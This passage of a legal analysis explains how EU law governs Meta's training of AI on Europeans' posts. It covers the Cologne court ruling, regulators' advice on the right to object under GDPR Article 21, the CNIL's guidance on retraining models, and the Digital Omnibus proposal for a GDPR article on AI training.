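The court also argued that a literal reading of Article 9 would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in Europe, even though the AI Act aims to give Europe a leading role. This is a serious practical concern, but the court had already noted that the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so it is doubtful that the Act's general aims can justify an exception that legislators did not write. The judges evidently considered the point open, since they left a possible referral to the Court of Justice for the main proceedings.

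The consumer organisation's other argument rested on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest platforms to obtain consent before combining personal data from different services. The court held that Meta did not "combine" data by putting partly de-identified material from Facebook and Instagram into one training set, because it did not link the same person's accounts on the two services. The court acknowledged that some German legal scholars disagreed. In its guidance, the CNIL warns that a platform may also need consent under the DMA if it uses data from one service in another. The consumer organisation had not relied on this separate rule, so the court did not decide whether it applied.

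The ruling was final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), but it settled only the application for an interim order. Meta began training four days later.

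## The CNIL's advice to users and the right to object since April 2025

The Cologne court let Meta train on years of old posts largely because users could object or make the posts private. These options protect people only if they know about the objection form and understand what it covers. Several data protection authorities published advice on this in April and May 2025, and the CNIL has a guide for users of Meta's and other companies' AI services.

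### The CNIL's guide

The guide, whose French title begins "IA : comment s'opposer" ("AI: how to object"), covers the reuse of personal data to train chatbots. According to the University of Lausanne's *Artificial Intelligence and privacy*, the version of 16 October 2025 has step-by-step instructions for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, LinkedIn, WhatsApp and several other services. In ChatGPT, a user objects by unticking a box in the settings. For Meta, the CNIL directs people to the company's objection forms and explains that they can object even without an account.

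The CNIL does not say in the guide whether any of these companies comply with the GDPR, so an entry is neither approval of the practice nor a finding against it. The University of Lausanne goes further than the CNIL by presenting the guide as a reminder that companies may not train on people's data without consent. The CNIL accepts that training without consent can be lawful, and people need an objection form mainly when a company has not asked for their consent.

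Users could easily misunderstand the position on WhatsApp. Sortiraparis' *Facebook, Instagram... Meta collects your data for AI as of May 27* (2025) reported the CNIL as saying that WhatsApp was not affected for the moment. *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025), an AFP report in Fortune, likewise listed private WhatsApp conversations as excluded. But Meta AI also runs inside WhatsApp, and questions to it are not private messages between people. The Hamburg data protection authority warned that Meta, by its own account, also trained on people's exchanges with its chatbots, and that Meta offered no way to object to this.

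If Meta also relies on legitimate interest to use conversations with its chatbot, Article 21 gives users a right to object even without a form. They would have to write to Meta and give their reasons, which is much harder than submitting a form. A simpler precaution is not to tell the chatbot anything private.

### Advice from Hamburg and Italy

Hamburg's advice covered only Meta and described the objection form in more detail. Users could find the form in the Facebook and Instagram apps and, unlike in 2024, didn't have to give reasons. Meta confirmed each objection in the app or by email. One objection covered all the accounts a user had linked in Meta's Accounts Centre, but users had to object separately for each unlinked account.

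The Italian authority, the Garante, put more emphasis on people who do not use Meta's services. In a note of 29 April 2025, reported by Giovanni Negri in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, it pointed out that they too could object, because users might have published information about them. It added that people could exercise the same right against other companies' AI systems, which was much the same advice as the CNIL's.

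Meta uses the data of people who do nothing on the basis of legitimate interest, not consent, but some of the publicity confused silence with consent. Negri said Meta was treating silence as consent, and Iceland's authority told people that Meta would assume they had agreed if they did nothing, according to Island.is' *Meta plans to use Facebook and Instagram data to train artificial intelligence* (2025).

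### What an objection changes

If a user objected for an account on 20 May 2025, Meta could not use anything posted publicly from that account, including old posts such as a holiday photo from 2012, in the training that began a week later or in any later training. Users who had already objected in 2024 and received Meta's confirmation did not need to object again. The objection did not cover conversations with Meta AI or copies of the posts on other websites, from which Meta may also collect data.

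If she waited until July 2025, Meta may have trained on the photo in the meantime. Her objection would keep the photo and anything she posted later out of future training, but it would not change a model that Meta had already trained. During training, a program runs through the data many times and slightly adjusts the model's parameters each time. The effect of one photo is therefore spread over many parameters and mixed with the effects of the rest of the training data. Deleting the photo from Meta's files would not change those parameters.

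Many people nevertheless believed that they could not object after 27 May. Sortiraparis told its readers that morning that they had only a few hours left to object. It also wrongly reported that the EDPB had given Meta its approval in December. Data protection authorities probably contributed to the misunderstanding about the deadline. Iceland's told users that they must object before the end of May, and in April Hamburg's had urged people to act quickly if they wanted to object.

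This was sound advice for anyone who wanted to stay out of the training altogether, but the right to object does not expire. Article 21 of the GDPR allows people to use it "at any time", and the Hamburg data protection authority repeated this on the day the training began. Someone who thinks it is too late to object may leave her posts available for every later model.

Suppose a friend had posted a public photo of her in a hospital bed. According to the Hamburg data protection authority, an objection from her own account does not cover it. Meta's use of the photo depends on whether the friend has objected, so she can ask the friend to object or to delete the photo. Sortiraparis mentions another form, for data that other people have posted, which would require her to identify the data and explain her reasons. The authority did not suggest that form for photos on other people's accounts, so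 it is uncertain how much it would help.

Her legal right is broader than the ordinary form covers. Article 21 lets people object to the use of data about them, no matter who posted it. She could send Meta the photo, explain that it reveals her state of health, and ask Meta to leave it out of its AI training. Meta would then have to consider her reasons. But she can only do this if she knows the photo exists, and people often don't know what others have posted about them.

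People with no account have to use a separate form, which requires more detail and supporting documents. Hamburg's data protection authority said the form could be used to object to the use of data from the public internet and data that Meta had licensed from other companies. Meta had already trained on such sources before it turned to Europeans' posts, so the 27 May deadline mattered little for people without accounts. They can object to future training but, like the woman who waited until July, they cannot remove their data from an existing model.

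There appear to be no public figures on how many people have objected. A low figure would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that people did not mind, never saw the notice, or thought it was too late to object.

### What the CNIL asks of developers

The CNIL's advice to developers goes further than its advice to users. Its *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) explains that people have rights over the training data and, unless the model is anonymous, over the trained model too. The company has to do different work to meet each set of rights.

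#### Training data

People can ask for a copy of the data about them, have errors corrected, and in some cases have the data deleted. A company that doesn't need to identify people in its training set does not have to keep their names just to answer such requests. But people may supply something that helps the company find their data, such as a username or a picture. Someone who appears in a friend's photo, for example, could supply that photo.

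The CNIL's examples of the personal grounds that Article 21 requires include compromising photographs and things a person wrote online as a minor. For data collected from the web, it recommends a list where people can register an objection before the company collects anything. A company that has shared its training set must normally tell the recipients when it corrects or erases someone's data.

A person can object only if she knows where a company got her data. The CNIL (2025) accepts that a company with a large number of sources may describe them in general terms in its public notice, for example by category. But it expects a company that collects data from websites to keep the exact page addresses, so that the company can give them to a person who asks about her own data.

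#### Trained models

The CNIL agrees with Hamburg that a company generally cannot find the parameters that correspond to one person. It says the company should still ask the person for details that help it search, and then test with carefully chosen questions whether the model has memorised anything about them. If the company finds nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling the person so.

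The main remedy is to remove the person's data from the training data and retrain the model, which a company can do if it still has the training data. The CNIL wants companies to consider this unless it would be disproportionate, which depends mostly on how sensitive the data are and how much harm their disclosure could do. A company may handle several requests in one round of retraining. It normally has one month to respond, which it can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests. After retraining, it should give its users the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to stop using the old one.

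Under this approach, the woman who objected in July would probably not get the model retrained over a holiday photo. She would have a better case over the hospital picture, particularly if the model reproduced details from it, but three months is a short time to retrain a large model. The CNIL evidently knows that these remedies are imperfect, since it also advises companies to leave a reasonable interval between assembling the data and training on them, during which an objection is fully effective.

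The guidance does not determine what Meta must do. If a company claims compelling grounds for refusing an objection, the CNIL advises it to consider the risk that the model will disclose the person's data. Objections made through Meta's ordinary form were not subject to this test.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a legal basis for developing and operating AI. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU laws that the Commission said would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposed Article 88c would also have given people an unconditional right to object, so they would not have needed a reason and the company could not have refused.

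The Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Its text renumbers the article as 88bis and drops the unconditional right to object. It refers instead to the existing right in Article 21, which requires personal grounds and which a company can sometimes override.

This might change little for Meta's users at first, because Meta already chooses to offer more than Article 21 requires. The Commission's text would have required Meta to accept every objection, but under the Council's text, Meta could again ask for reasons and refuse people who simply did not want to take part.

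#### Would the balancing test survive?

noyb's *AI*, a statement of 23 October 2026, contains the harshest criticism. Schrems called the Council's text a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb argues that the law would automatically assume that an AI company's interest overrides people's rights, even for people who had never been its customers and for data from decades ago. It had objected to a leaked draft on similar grounds in September.

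The German website KIberblick reads the text differently. Its *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights, because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains that test. This is the more natural reading. noyb's claim is better understood as a prediction that companies, authorities and courts would treat the balance as already settled once the law named AI training as a legitimate interest. That could well happen, but the text would not require it.

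noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. It points out that Article 21, and the general duty in Article 24 to take suitable technical and organisational measures, would apply even if the Council had not mentioned them. The Council's references therefore add nothing to what people have now, while the Commission's unconditional right would have added something.

#### Sensitive data and pseudonyms

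The Council would also allow a limited exception for sensitive data. According to KIberblick, it would cover only data that ended up in a training set incidentally. If the company found such data, it would have to delete them or, where that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

This would address the problem that the Cologne court solved by comparing AI training with a search engine. It would be stricter in one respect, since Meta would have to act when it found the hospital photo, without waiting for the woman to complain. Its effect on Meta is still uncertain, because critics could argue that a company that knows such data are there does not collect them incidentally.

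The data protection authorities' main success so far concerns the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted to narrow it, which could have taken some pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, outside the GDPR. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed this in a joint opinion. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition. But the Council added an article under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned. That would help Meta little with its own users' posts, because Meta knows whose accounts they came from.

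#### The case for the change

Supporters mostly cite lower costs and greater legal certainty. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a reply to an EU advisory committee, the European Commission says it aims to simplify digital rules and reduce administrative work while upholding fundamental rights. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister speaking for the Council presidency, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Developers already rely on legitimate interest, but its use for AI training has been disputed, and a clear rule would remove some of that uncertainty.

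The EDPB and the CNIL had already accepted that legitimate interest can justify AI training, so the new article would help careful companies less than this argument suggests. These companies would still have to apply the legitimate interest test, and disputes like the one over Meta have mostly been about the test's result. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, argued that the Commission's original proposals on AI training would create more problems than they solved, as White notes. noyb says the change would mainly help large American companies, which have far more data and capital than their European competitors.

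The European federation of teachers' unions also urged governments to reject the leaked draft because companies could train AI on students' and teachers' data (ETUCE, *Students are not for Data Mining*, 2026). *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reported that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The survey was small and covered one industry, but the reform is supposed to make these professionals' work easier. Industry considers the EU's deregulation too slow, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026).

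#### Where the proposal stands

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI provision. Both may be right, because the vote was on the whole package, and the German objections that Rudl describes concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

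The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position but should do so in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores amendments by their effect on privacy. Once it has a position, Parliament can negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission, and it could try to restore the unconditional right to object. As of December 2026 the package is not law, and Article 21 still applies to Meta's training as it did in May 2025.
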